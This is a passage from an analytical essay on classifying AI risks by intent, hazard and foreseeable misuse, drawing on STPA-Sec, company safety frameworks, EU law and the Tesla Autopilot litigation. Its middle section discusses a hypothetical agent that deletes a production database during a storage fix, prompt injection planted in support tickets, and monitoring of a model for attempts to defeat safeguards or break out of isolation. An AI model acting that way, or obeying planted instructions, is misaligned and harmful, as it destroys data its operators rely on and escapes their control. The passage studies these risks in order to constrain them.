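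Suppose the provider that released its chatbot despite failed tests had found one wrong dose in every 1,000 answers. If patients ask 100,000 questions about doses, and one wrong dose in ten causes an injury, the provider should expect about 100 wrong doses and ten injuries. The manager who approves the release could be on any of the four steps.

| Step | State of mind | The manager who approves the release |
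|---|---|---|
| **Purpose** | Wants the harm | Hopes that injured patients will ruin the hospital's reputation |
| **Knowledge** | Does not want the harm, but is practically certain that it will happen | Works out that about ten patients will be injured, and releases the chatbot for the income |
| **Recklessness** | Is aware of a serious, unjustified risk and takes it | Thinks that doctors will probably catch the errors, knows that they may not, and releases the chatbot to beat a rival |
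| **Negligence** | Is unaware of a serious, unjustified risk that a careful person would have noticed | Never opens the test report |

The chatbot, its error rate and the injuries are the same in every row. A scheme based only on whether someone meant harm would single out the first manager and treat the other three alike. Scott and Yampolskiy's four levels are better because they include negligence, but none of them fits a manager who foresees injuries and accepts them.

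The boundary between knowledge and recklessness shifts with scale. If each answer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of injuring a patient, 100,000 answers will almost certainly injure somebody. By that reasoning, nearly every provider with millions of users knowingly causes harm, including one whose chatbot prevents far more wrong doses than it causes. People classifying these cases therefore also have to ask whether the risk was justified, which depends on the benefits and the cost of a fix.

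It is also hard to tell who in an organisation knew what. The testers in this example knew about the errors even if the manager did not. Uber's operators told investigators that they met jaywalking pedestrians, and their training prepared them for this, but the software did not account for jaywalkers. The case for negligence is strong because the company had no formal safety plan and its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times.

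Recklessness is harder to establish, although there is some evidence for it. Uber knew that some operators used their phones at the wheel, yet it still relied on a single operator in emergencies. *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018) reports that a manager in the self-driving division had raised concerns days before the crash. But a general warning about safety does not prove that the engineers who set the braking rules understood this particular danger. The NTSB does not assign fault, so its findings do not settle how culpable anyone at Uber was.

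Rob Bensinger, who also replied to Krueger, saw a practical drawback in labels such as "recklessness". A researcher who does not feel reckless may conclude that the risk concerns somebody else. Arguments about people's psychology may also distract from the properties of the AI system. This is a good reason not to organise technical work by people's state of mind. An engineer correcting the chatbot's doses needs to know which answers are wrong, but does not need to know why the manager released the chatbot.

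A scheme based on what people knew can also reward ignorance. A manager who never orders tests cannot know that the system would have failed them. Uber had cameras pointed at its operators but rarely reviewed the recordings, so it had little chance of noticing that this operator was watching her phone. The scheme therefore needs a step for negligence, which covers what people should have found out.

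### A category for wilful indifference

Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell's *TASRA* (2023) sorts large-scale risks from AI into six types by accountability, based on whose actions led to the risk, whether those people acted as a unified group, and whether they acted deliberately. In one type, responsibility is spread so widely that no creator is mainly accountable. In two others, an AI system's effects are bigger or worse than its creators expected. The other three are wilful indifference, use as a weapon by criminals, and use as a weapon by states.

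Wilful indifference covers creators who allow serious harm as a side effect of pursuing something else, such as profit. Critch and Russell illustrate it with a fictional company, X-corp, where an employee manages to bring in an outside non-profit to audit the ethics of its AI use. They conclude that giving developers methods for building safe AI will not be enough, because some may not care to use them. They also want AI systems whose decisions people can interpret, so that indifferent creators have fewer opportunities to "look the other way". In terms of the four steps, an audit or an interpretable system makes it harder for a manager to remain merely negligent, because it shows them the evidence of harm.

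The category corresponds roughly to knowledge and the worst kinds of recklessness. The manager who expects ten injuries and wants the income belongs in it. The manager who never opened the test report probably fits better under effects that were worse than expected. The category also does not describe engineers who care about safety but fear for their jobs, as some at Uber may have.

Critch and Russell's scheme therefore keeps the division between misuse and failure and adds a missing middle. It still covers deliberate misuse, with separate types for criminals and states that use AI as a weapon. The middle is not sharply bounded. *TASRA* introduces wilful indifference as something that makes the harms in its earlier types more likely, so it can accompany those harms as well as being a separate type.

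A middle category is still useful because it calls for different remedies. Neither deterring fraudsters nor giving engineers better tools stops a provider from ignoring its own tests, but audits, a duty to disclose test results and the prospect of liability might. Lawsuits alleging negligent release depend on what the provider should have known, whereas product liability can apply even if the provider was careful.

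Competition is better recorded separately than as another category. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* takes this view, treating structure as a perspective on any risk, including those usually called accidents or misuse. A race with a rival could lead one manager to release a chatbot despite a known danger and another to skip the tests that would have revealed it. Replacing either manager might prevent one bad release, but a rule requiring every provider to test for wrong doses would also remove the advantage of skipping the tests.

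## The case for classifying by hazard instead of intent

A rule requiring every provider to test for wrong drug doses applies whatever causes the errors. Some safety engineers would classify risks the same way. They start with the hazard, such as a chatbot giving wrong doses, and then list everything that could cause it, malicious or not. For the hospital's chatbot, the causes would include gaps in the training data, a patient's ambiguous question, falsified records, and a manager who never opened the test report.

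Engineers have traditionally analysed safety, which concerns unintended harm, separately from security, which concerns deliberate attacks. In *Systems thinking for safety and security*, Young and Leveson (2013) shifted the focus of security analysis from the threat that sets off a loss to the wider system that the threat exploits. Their reasoning is partly practical. Investigators may never learn what the person behind an event intended, and a company controls the design of its own system but has little control over who attacks it. Young and Leveson still consider attackers, but only late in the analysis.

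They think the same analysis can cover both, and use friendly fire as an example. It usually happens because someone mistakes a friendly aircraft for an enemy one. The mistake may come from an accidental loss of information or from false information from an enemy, but the result is the same unsafe command. They describe Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged centrifuges, similarly. The control system had a false reading of the centrifuges' speed and commanded them to speed up when they were already at their maximum.

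Leveson (2020), in *Safety and Security Are Two Sides of the Same Coin*, proposes a single definition that covers both safety and security. She argues that people can define words however they like, so the best definitions are the ones that lead to the most effective solutions. It is reasonable to judge the hazard-based approach by the same test.

### Young and Leveson's joint method

Leveson had earlier developed a model of accidents for safety engineering. Older models treat an accident like a row of dominoes, in which one broken part or human error knocks over the next until a loss occurs. In her model, losses can also come from unsafe interactions between parts that all work properly, so engineers have to keep the behaviour of the whole system within safe limits. The method for analysing hazards on this basis is called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), and the version that includes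 security is STPA-Sec. It has six steps:

1. Analysts list the losses that they will not accept. For a nuclear power station, these include a release of radioactivity and a failure to produce power.
2. They identify the hazards, or vulnerabilities in the language of security, that could lead to those losses.
3. They draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands and what information comes back. It includes managers as well as machines.
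4. They look for unsafe actions of four kinds: a command that creates a hazard, the absence of a command that would have prevented one, a command at the wrong time or in the wrong order, and a command that lasts too long or stops too soon.
5. They work out what could cause each unsafe action. Deliberate causes enter the analysis here.
6. They set constraints on the system's behaviour and choose controls to enforce them.

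The safety and security analyses are identical until the fifth step, but the evidence offered by the method's developers was much stronger for accidents than for attacks. They reported that STPA found all the accident scenarios that older techniques found, along with many others, and apparently took less time. Its security version, STPA-Sec, was still in early case studies at the time, and a formal comparison with teams of human attackers was not yet complete.

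### An agent that can delete a database

*Position* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent, a system that can take actions such as running commands, whose task is to fix a shortage of storage space. It does so by deleting the company's production database, the live database the business depends on.

Suppose the database holds customer records. The company would not accept losing those records permanently or having its service interrupted for long. The hazard is a state in which the live database is missing or damaged and no usable copy exists. In the control structure, an engineer gives the agent a task, the agent sends commands to the database server, and the server reports how much space is left. The agent also reads support tickets, which anyone can write.

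The agent could act unsafely in all four ways. It could delete live records, fail to make a backup before a risky change, delete an old backup before the new one is complete, or keep deleting after it has freed enough space.

The company needs to ask about intent only when it looks for causes. The agent might delete live records because the live database and a test copy have similar names, or because an instruction to "free up space" seemed to permit it. An attacker might also cause the deletion through prompt injection, in which a third party plants instructions in material that an AI system reads and then follows, such as a support ticket. Or an attacker might steal an engineer's password and give the order directly.

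The table compares some constraints that the company could adopt. The effects follow from how each constraint works and are not measurements.

| Constraint | Effect on a mistaken agent | Effect on an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's account has no permission to delete live data | Prevents the deletion | Prevents a deletion through the agent, but not through another account that has permission |
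| The agent cannot alter the backups | Keeps the data recoverable | Keeps the data recoverable, unless the attacker can reach the backups another way |
| Deletions become final only after a day | Gives staff time to notice | Gives staff time to notice, unless the attacker can hide the deletion or cancel the delay |
| Software checks that each action serves the agent's current task | Blocks a deletion that the storage problem does not justify | May allow the deletion if the planted instruction has replaced the task |
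| The live and test databases have clearly different names | Makes a mix-up less likely | Almost none |
| The agent takes commands only from authorised staff | Almost none, since an engineer did assign the task | Blocks instructions planted in support tickets |
| Staff need a second proof of identity to sign in | None | Stops an attacker who has only a password |

Removing the permission, protecting the backups and delaying deletion all protect against both a mistaken agent and an attacker. They limit the dangerous action or its consequences, so the agent's reason for attempting it matters less. This is the best argument for starting with the hazard. A company with one team for accidents and another for attacks might pay for these measures twice, or each team might leave them to the other.

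Clearer names help only against mistakes, though, and source checks and sign-in rules only against attackers. Engineers must also design the shared constraints with attackers in mind. A backup on a drive the agent can write to would survive many mistakes, but an attacker who knew about it could have the agent erase it first.

Siu and colleagues propose four checks that help explain the differences: whether a command comes from someone with the authority to give it, whether the agent's overall task is authorised, whether each action serves that task, and whether information stays where it belongs. The agent that wrongly deletes the database during a storage fix passes the first two checks and fails the third. If a planted instruction causes the deletion, the agent fails the first two but passes the third, because the deletion serves the task that the attacker supplied. A company that used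 only one of these checks would fail to stop one of the two deletions.

They also point out that dangerous actions are hard to classify without context. One member of the team examined all 45 attack tasks in two tests of agents' resistance to prompt injection and could think of a plausible legitimate reason for every one. For example, transferring $30,000 in instalments of under $10,000 looks like an attempt to avoid scrutiny, but a customer might be moving a house deposit within a daily transfer limit. The researcher only had to imagine one innocent case for each task, so the exercise doesn't show how common such cases are, but it does show that a company can't simply ban every action an attacker might want. For the database, it would do better to forbid only the deletions that nobody can reverse.

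### "Misuse cases" with and without malice

Some practical guidance already lists deliberate and accidental routes to harm together. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) gives recommendations to accompany a voluntary framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It borrows the term "misuse case" from cybersecurity and uses it for any way an attacker or an intended user could misuse a system, whether maliciously or by accident.

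Their reason is efficiency, because one search can find weaknesses and remedies for both misuse and failure. They give the example of input validation, in which software accepts only inputs that meet specific criteria. The company's database server could reject any deletion request covering more than a hundred records. This would stop both a confused agent and an attacker from deleting everything in one request. An attacker who knew the limit could send many smaller requests, however, so the company would also need a limit on the total.

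Barrett and colleagues keep some distinctions. They want teams to record whether each misuse case is a way to attack the AI system or a way to use the system to attack someone else. Teams can also use separate terms for malicious misuse and accidental interactions if they consistently consider both. Barrett and colleagues recommend including security staff in the search for misuse cases, along with people who work on product development, user experience and ethics.

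A drawback of the shared vocabulary is that its definition of "adversary" can include intended users who take harmful actions, so the term no longer indicates whether there is anyone to deter. A team that uses the combined list would still need to record intent for each route, because requiring a second proof of identity won't stop an honest employee from typing the wrong command.

### Capability thresholds in company frameworks

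AI companies have partly adopted the hazard-based approach in their safety frameworks, which explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical, at which the company must respond.

According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can independently find unknown weaknesses in secure systems, or if it can plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets with little or no human guidance. This threshold is the same whether a criminal requests the attack, a thief steals the model and uses it, or the model attacks without being asked.

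OpenAI's Preparedness Framework names its risk categories after capabilities, but intent still affects which safeguards OpenAI chooses. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the 2025 version, reports that High biological and chemical capabilities trigger security controls and, for models released outside the company, safeguards against misuse. According to the post, cybersecurity is the only category that also triggers safeguards against misalignment. If so, OpenAI's safeguards depend on whether it expects harm from misuse, misalignment or both.

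Events in 2026 gave OpenAI a reason to plan for misaligned behaviour as well as misuse. In August, on preliminary evidence, it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that such capabilities make misaligned behaviour more dangerous even during training and testing. At that stage the model has no outside customers who could misuse it. OpenAI therefore extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools, and its monitors look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. It said it needed an approach that went beyond its existing framework.

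OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes training frontier models without live internet access, inside several layers of isolation. The company has teams of its strongest models try to break out. This isolation resembles the database company's decision to remove the agent's permission to delete. If the isolation holds, it prevents an attack on outside systems whether the model made a mistake, pursued its own aim or followed a planted instruction. OpenAI does not expect it to hold every time, and combines it with monitoring.

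European policy uses a more mixed set of headings. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models can sign the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code specifies four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for the same four. OpenAI (2026) says it published that document to explain how its practices align with the Code and Californian law, and that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach.

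None of the Code's four headings uses the word "misuse", but not all of them name capabilities. The CBRN and cyber offence headings mostly cover what a model could enable people to do. Harmful manipulation could come from a fraudster, from a company that designs its chatbot to keep users hooked, or from a model that nobody told to manipulate. Loss of control means people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model, so it is close to what other schemes call misalignment. As described earlier, Google DeepMind's researchers separated misuse and misalignment more explicitly.

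Classifying by hazard can also leave risks out. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria, many from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and the median was 18%. The frameworks tended to concentrate on predefined categories such as CBRN and cyber offence, and most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks. Measures against loss of control were "vastly underdeveloped", and companies usually described research they hoped to do instead of such measures.

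These scores measure companies' written promises, which may differ from what the companies do. Still, the scores suggest that the companies have adopted only part of the approach that Young and Leveson recommend. A company that begins with a list of known capabilities can miss a danger that isn't on it. Young and Leveson's method begins with a short list of unacceptable losses and works back to the hazards that could cause them. This gives analysts a better chance of finding unfamiliar hazards, although any list can leave something out. Capability headings can also overlap, as "weapons" and "dangerous capabilities" do in the MIT AI Risk Repository.

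### What a list without attackers misses

Critics reply that a hazard list can badly underestimate a rare failure if nobody on the team thinks about attackers, who search for such failures. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, explain this as a difference in what engineers try to minimise. Let L(d, x) be the loss when a system with design d receives input x. Work on accidents usually looks for the design with the lowest average loss over the inputs that people expect:

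min over d of E[L(d, x)]

Work on security looks for the design that does least badly on the most damaging input an attacker could choose:

min over d of max over x of L(d, x)

Qi and colleagues point out that a failure that happens by accident once in a million times may happen every time for an attacker who controls what triggers it. Suppose one support ticket in a million contains, by chance, words that make the agent delete the database. A company that receives 10,000 tickets a year would expect this about once a century and would probably make it a low priority.

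This is a serious objection to hazard lists that rank entries by how often they occur in normal use. It is weaker against STPA-Sec, which includes deliberate causes and looks for commands that could lead to losses under worst-case conditions. But the method works only if the analysts think of the attacker's route at the fifth step, and a team of safety engineers may not.

The history of medical devices suggests that such oversights happen. Qi and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration already required manufacturers to manage safety risks, yet had to issue guidance in 2014 to ensure that they explicitly considered cybersecurity. A 2022 law made this a requirement. The general duty to manage risk had evidently not been enough to make manufacturers plan for attackers, although this history doesn't show how much harm resulted.

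Their evidence from AI is weaker. They searched a technical report on Meta's Llama 2 model and found "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, and none of those five were in a discussion of AI security. A word count is a crude measure, since writers can use the word "safety" when they discuss attacks.

Conversely, a team that thinks only about determined attackers may reject an inexpensive measure because an attacker could get round it, even though it would prevent many accidents. Watermarks, for example, are hidden signals that identify text or images as the work of AI. Someone who wants to pass off AI text as human may be able to remove the watermark by rewording the text. The watermark can still help readers when nobody has tried to remove it, so a single verdict on whether watermarks work would mislead either the safety team or the security team.

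Qi and colleagues therefore want a single risk management process that states its safety and security objectives separately. They define safety as preventing harm that a system might do to the world around it, and security as protecting the system from hostile outsiders. They accept that the two are connected, because an attack on the system can lead it to harm others. They also accept that it is sometimes hard to say whether a case is adversarial, such as when users feed a chatbot hostile inputs for fun.

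Another practical reason to keep the entries distinct is that people can't always share them in the same way. Qi and colleagues report that when the United States considered helping other countries with nuclear safety and security, it often found safety technology easier to share, because information about security could expose weaknesses in its own systems. Chinese and Russian each use a single word for safety and security, so negotiators had to spell out which one they meant. Similarly, after an incident, the database company could safely publish how two similar names confused its agent, but it should not publish the wording of a planted instruction that still works.

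The disagreement with Young and Leveson is smaller than it first appears, since both pairs of ideas fit in one process and the remaining question is how early that process should consider the attacker. For the database, the company could keep one entry for the loss of live data and list the shared constraints once in that entry. It would then need two tests. In the first, the agent would work through ordinary storage problems, including some with confusing names and vague instructions. In the second, people who knew how the agent worked would try to make it delete the data. The company would not count passing the first test as evidence that the agent would pass the second.

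## The case for holding makers to foreseeable misuse

A company that tests its agent against both mistakes and attacks still has to decide which bad uses to plan for. A common answer in product safety and law is that makers should plan for any use they could have expected and guarded against, whether or not the user means harm. On this view, the provider of the hospital's chatbot should plan for a patient who enters the wrong weight as well as an attacker who tampers with the doses.

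This position focuses on what a careful maker would have foreseen rather than on the user's state of mind. It resembles the negligence step in criminal law, applied to the maker. A second condition is that the maker could reasonably have done something about the misuse. Most of the disagreement is about how far each condition extends when the user is a criminal.

### The engineering definition

ISO/IEC Guide 51, *Safety aspects* (2014), gives guidance on safety to the committees that write technical standards for products at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that the supplier did not intend but that can result from "readily predictable human behaviour", including the behaviour of children, elderly people and people with disabilities. The definition does not mention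 motive.

Under the guide's procedure, designers identify the likely users, then the intended use and foreseeable misuse, and then the hazards that arise from either. They estimate the risk from each hazard and reduce it until it is tolerable. They should first try to make the design itself safe, then add guards, and only then rely on instructions and warnings, because guards can fail and people may not follow instructions. Under the guide, designers should allow for predictable behaviour even if suppliers feel that customers are using the product wrongly.

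Suppose a patient weighs 150 pounds, or 68 kilograms, and types "150" into a chatbot that reads weights in kilograms. For a drug dosed at 10 milligrams per kilogram, the chatbot recommends 1,500 milligrams instead of 680. A provider following Guide 51 would first redesign the chatbot, perhaps so that patients must choose a unit, and then add a guard, such as a pharmacist's check on unusually high doses. Writing "kilograms only" in the instructions would not be enough on its own.

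The guide is less helpful on people who mean harm. *Reasonably foreseeable misuse*, an entry in the online glossary of the Serbian standards institute (ISS), defines the term similarly and notes that such misuse can be intentional or unintentional. But intentional misuse need not be malicious. The nurse using the writing assistant for doses may know that it was not built for them.

Standards for medical devices go further and put some bad uses in a separate category called "abnormal use", which covers sabotage, gross negligence and deliberate disregard of safety information, according to the Johner Institute, a consultancy. The institute's example is a hospital technician who disables a respirator's alarms to avoid setting them off by accident. The technician means no harm, and a maker could probably predict the behaviour. The engineering tradition therefore clearly supports planning for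 careless users, but it is less consistent about saboteurs and some well-meaning staff.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), builds on the same idea. It defines reasonably foreseeable misuse in relation to the system's intended purpose, which Article 3 bases on the provider's own instructions, sales materials, public statements and technical documentation. Providers therefore have considerable control over what counts as the intended purpose.

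CEE Legal Matters' *How AI’s intended purpose could define companies’ EU regulatory burden* gives an example. Suppose Microsoft's terms forbid customers from using Copilot, its AI assistant, to filter job applications, and a company does so anyway. The company may have changed the system's intended purpose and made it high-risk. If so, the company takes on the duties of a provider, perhaps without realising it.

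The Act's required analysis of foreseeable misuse limits this control to some extent, because forbidding a use in the terms does not make it harder to predict. But whether a system is high-risk generally depends on its intended purpose, so a provider that never intended its chatbot for a high-risk use may not have to carry out that analysis.

For high-risk systems, Article 9 requires risk management throughout the system's life. Providers must evaluate the risks of both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. The article covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. Much like Guide 51, it puts safer design first, then controls on the remaining risks, then information and training for deployers.

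Article 15 explicitly requires high-risk systems to be resilient to attackers as well as to errors and faults. It covers attempts by unauthorised people to change a system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its weaknesses. These attacks include poisoning training data and designing inputs to make a model err. The provider of a high-risk dosing system must therefore consider confused patients under Article 9 and attackers under Article 15, and is responsible for the different work each article requires.

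These duties are not yet in force for most systems. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, has postponed them for the uses in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* gives 2 August 2030 for high-risk systems intended for public authorities. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports a deadline of 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. A chatbot built to calculate doses would probably count as a medical device and so fall under the 2028 deadline.

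A general chatbot that writes letters is usually not a high-risk system, so Articles 9 and 15 do little about the fraudster. The Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models, and the Code of Practice covers those duties.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

The AI Act mainly sets out what providers must do before harm occurs, while the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, determines who pays afterwards. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the maker was careless. The Directive treats software as a product, including AI systems that people use online, and the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer.

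Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people have a right to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including reasonably foreseeable use, the product's ability to keep learning, and cybersecurity requirements relevant to safety. Weak security alone can therefore make a product defective.

The European Commission's 2022 proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*, referred to foreseeable "use and misuse". Article 7 of the final Directive refers only to "use", but the recitals, which explain the articles, still cover misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances". Their examples are a machine operator who loses concentration and the predictable behaviour of children. Also under the recitals, a warning does not make a defective product safe.

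The case is weaker for criminal use. A later recital describes foreseeable use as including use that could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour", and writing a scam letter is predictable but not lawful. Recitals guide courts but do not bind them as articles do, and this one mainly concerns when a court should presume a defect. Even so, it gives a good argument to a provider whose chatbot worked properly but was used by a customer for fraud.

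The rule is different when an attacker exploits a defect. Under Article 13, courts may not reduce the maker's liability because a third party's act contributed to the damage. The recitals give the example of someone who exploits a cybersecurity weakness. Suppose an attacker uses such a weakness to change the hospital chatbot's answers, and a patient suffers €100,000 of damage. If the weakness made the chatbot defective, the patient can claim the full amount from the provider. The provider may then try to recover the money from the attacker, if it can find him.

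The patient must still prove that the chatbot was defective. A successful attack does not prove this, because people may not be entitled to expect protection against an extraordinary attack. A court can also reduce the compensation if the patient was at fault, for instance by failing to install an update that would have prevented the harm.

Makers' responsibility can continue after the sale. They can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the sale, but Article 11 removes this defence when the cause is software under their control or the lack of a necessary safety update. A provider that learns of a working attack and doesn't fix the weakness therefore risks liability.

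Makers can also escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. Courts judge this by the most advanced knowledge available, regardless of what the maker knew. The manager who never opened the test report could not rely on this defence, so the Directive does not reward ignorance.

The Directive covers only certain kinds of damage, including death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data. Someone who loses money to a scam letter is excluded because the Directive does not cover economic loss on its own. A company whose agent deletes its customer records is also excluded, both because companies cannot claim and because the data were professional. Both might still have claims under other laws.

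The new rules apply to products that makers place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The Directive originally set the cut-off at 9 December, but the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) made it a day earlier. The 1985 directive still covers earlier products, so both regimes will apply for years.

Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write the rules into national law, and many prepared late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from less than four months before the deadline, found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve other countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known progress. Germany published its law on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). On 4 December, Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability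 Directive* (2026) reported that Ireland had not published a draft, although the responsible department expected to meet the deadline.

National laws will also differ in places. Reed Smith notes that Finland will not allow makers the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, while Germany keeps it except for genetic engineering. Outside the EU, Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) reports that the Law Commission in Britain opened a consultation in October 2026 on applying strict product liability to software and AI. The Commission expects to publish a final report in late 2027.

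### Misuse and superseding cause in American law

American courts address similar questions through two doctrines, whose details vary by state. One is product misuse, which lets a maker argue that someone used the product in a way the maker could not reasonably have foreseen. If the misuse was foreseeable, this argument usually fails, though the user's fault may reduce the damages the maker owes.

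A superseding cause is a later event that relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability, even though the earlier wrong contributed to the harm. A third party's crime is sometimes a superseding cause. But under Section 449 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), an influential summary of American law, a third party's act, even a criminal one, does not relieve the defendant if the likelihood of that act is one of the hazards that made the defendant negligent. For example, a hotel that leaves a guest's lock broken can't escape liability by blaming the burglar, because the lock is meant to keep burglars out.

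By the same reasoning, a provider that carelessly lets its agent obey instructions planted in support tickets could not simply blame the attacker who planted them. The reasoning is less helpful to someone who sues over a scam letter, because they would first have to show that the provider was careless in supplying a tool that writes letters.

*Benavides v. Tesla* shows how these ideas apply when the user is careless. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that requires the driver to keep watching the road. According to Insurance Journal (2026), he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. It hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

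Nobody claimed that McGee was driving properly. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have designed the car for drivers like him. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, lists three features whose absence they called a defect:

- software that prevents drivers from using Autopilot on unsuitable roads;
- a camera that checks whether the driver is paying attention;
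- automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane.

They also argued that Tesla's warnings were inadequate.

Florida courts have two tests for a defective design, and foreseeable misuse is relevant to both. Under the first, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it as intended or "in a reasonably foreseeable manner". Under the second, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the lack of that alternative made the product unreasonably unsafe. A distracted driver is an obvious risk of a system that steers by itself most of the time, as the Uber crash in Tempe had shown a year earlier.

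Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that in August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible, and McGee the other 67%. The jury set compensatory damages at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, bringing the company's total to $243 million.

The jury treated McGee's misuse as a reason to divide responsibility, not as a complete defence. Under the EU's Directive, if the car was defective, a court could not use McGee's fault to reduce Tesla's liability to the people he hit, because he was a third party. Tesla could therefore owe them all the compensation, though national law would set the amount and the Directive does not provide for punitive damages.

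The Chamber and other business groups argue that the verdict misapplies Florida law. They call McGee reckless because he was pressing the accelerator and had overridden the car's safety features. They add that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash, which matters because Florida judges a design by the technology available when the maker built the product. They also point out that automatic braking for hazards outside the lane could make cars brake for things that aren't there, a trade-off that Uber's engineers also faced.

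This is advocacy for one side, but the point about technology is a fair one to consider in judging whether Tesla could have guarded against the misuse. It is a stronger objection to automatic braking than to limits on where Autopilot works, because those limits would not cause phantom braking. Juries do not give reasons, so the verdict does not show which of the three features persuaded this one.

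Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it, and Tesla has appealed. The two sides disagree about a pre-trial agreement that limits punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. Michigan Public (2025) explains that Tesla applies the limit to only its own $43 million share of the compensatory damages, which would cut its total bill to $172 million, while the plaintiffs apply it to the full $129 million.

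In July 2026, the Washington Legal Foundation argued to the Eleventh Circuit that Tesla's conduct was not reprehensible enough to justify punitive damages (*WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla*, 2026). The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to overturn the judgment or at least reduce the punitive award, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. In August, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) still listed the appeal as pending.

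Even if the verdict survives, it will be only a rough guide to the misuse of chatbots, because McGee was careless and meant no harm, and a car is plainly a product. Several families have sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's alleged role in deaths, but Ayanian points out in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* that American courts have typically viewed software as a service, so strict product liability may not apply.

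### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, applies the idea of foreseeability to much larger harms. It became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that does at least one of the following:

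- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Weapons assistance would normally involve a person who means harm, while a model could evade control without anyone wanting it to. A cyberattack could begin either way. SB 53 still applies the same duties to all three risks. Developers that have the most computationally demanding models and annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state.

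The law allows different safeguards for different risks. A developer's framework could describe checks on users who ask about pathogens in one part and tests for deception by the model in another. But the developer could not leave out loss of control by arguing that nobody had misused the model, or leave out weapons assistance by arguing that the criminal was to blame.

SB 53 is weaker than it may sound. It mainly requires developers to disclose their practices and follow what they have published, and it does not set a level of safety they must reach. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the law gives injured people no new claim for compensation. It also excludes risks from information already publicly available in a similar form, so a model that repeats a textbook would not normally count as creating a catastrophic risk.

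### The case for makers of general-purpose tools

Opponents argue that foreseeability is a workable test for ladders and cars but too broad a test for a tool with almost unlimited uses. A provider with 100 million users can expect about 100 of them to do something that only one person in a million would do. At that scale, nearly every kind of crime is foreseeable, although the provider does not know who will commit it or which request will lead to it. If foreseeability alone were enough, the provider would be liable for almost any misuse.

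Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that the provider often can't recognise a crime even while it is happening. A model asked to write a persuasive email may be unable to distinguish a marketing message from the start of a scam, because the harmful part may be a link or attachment the sender adds later. They conclude that defences against misuse mostly belong outside the model, for example in email filters.

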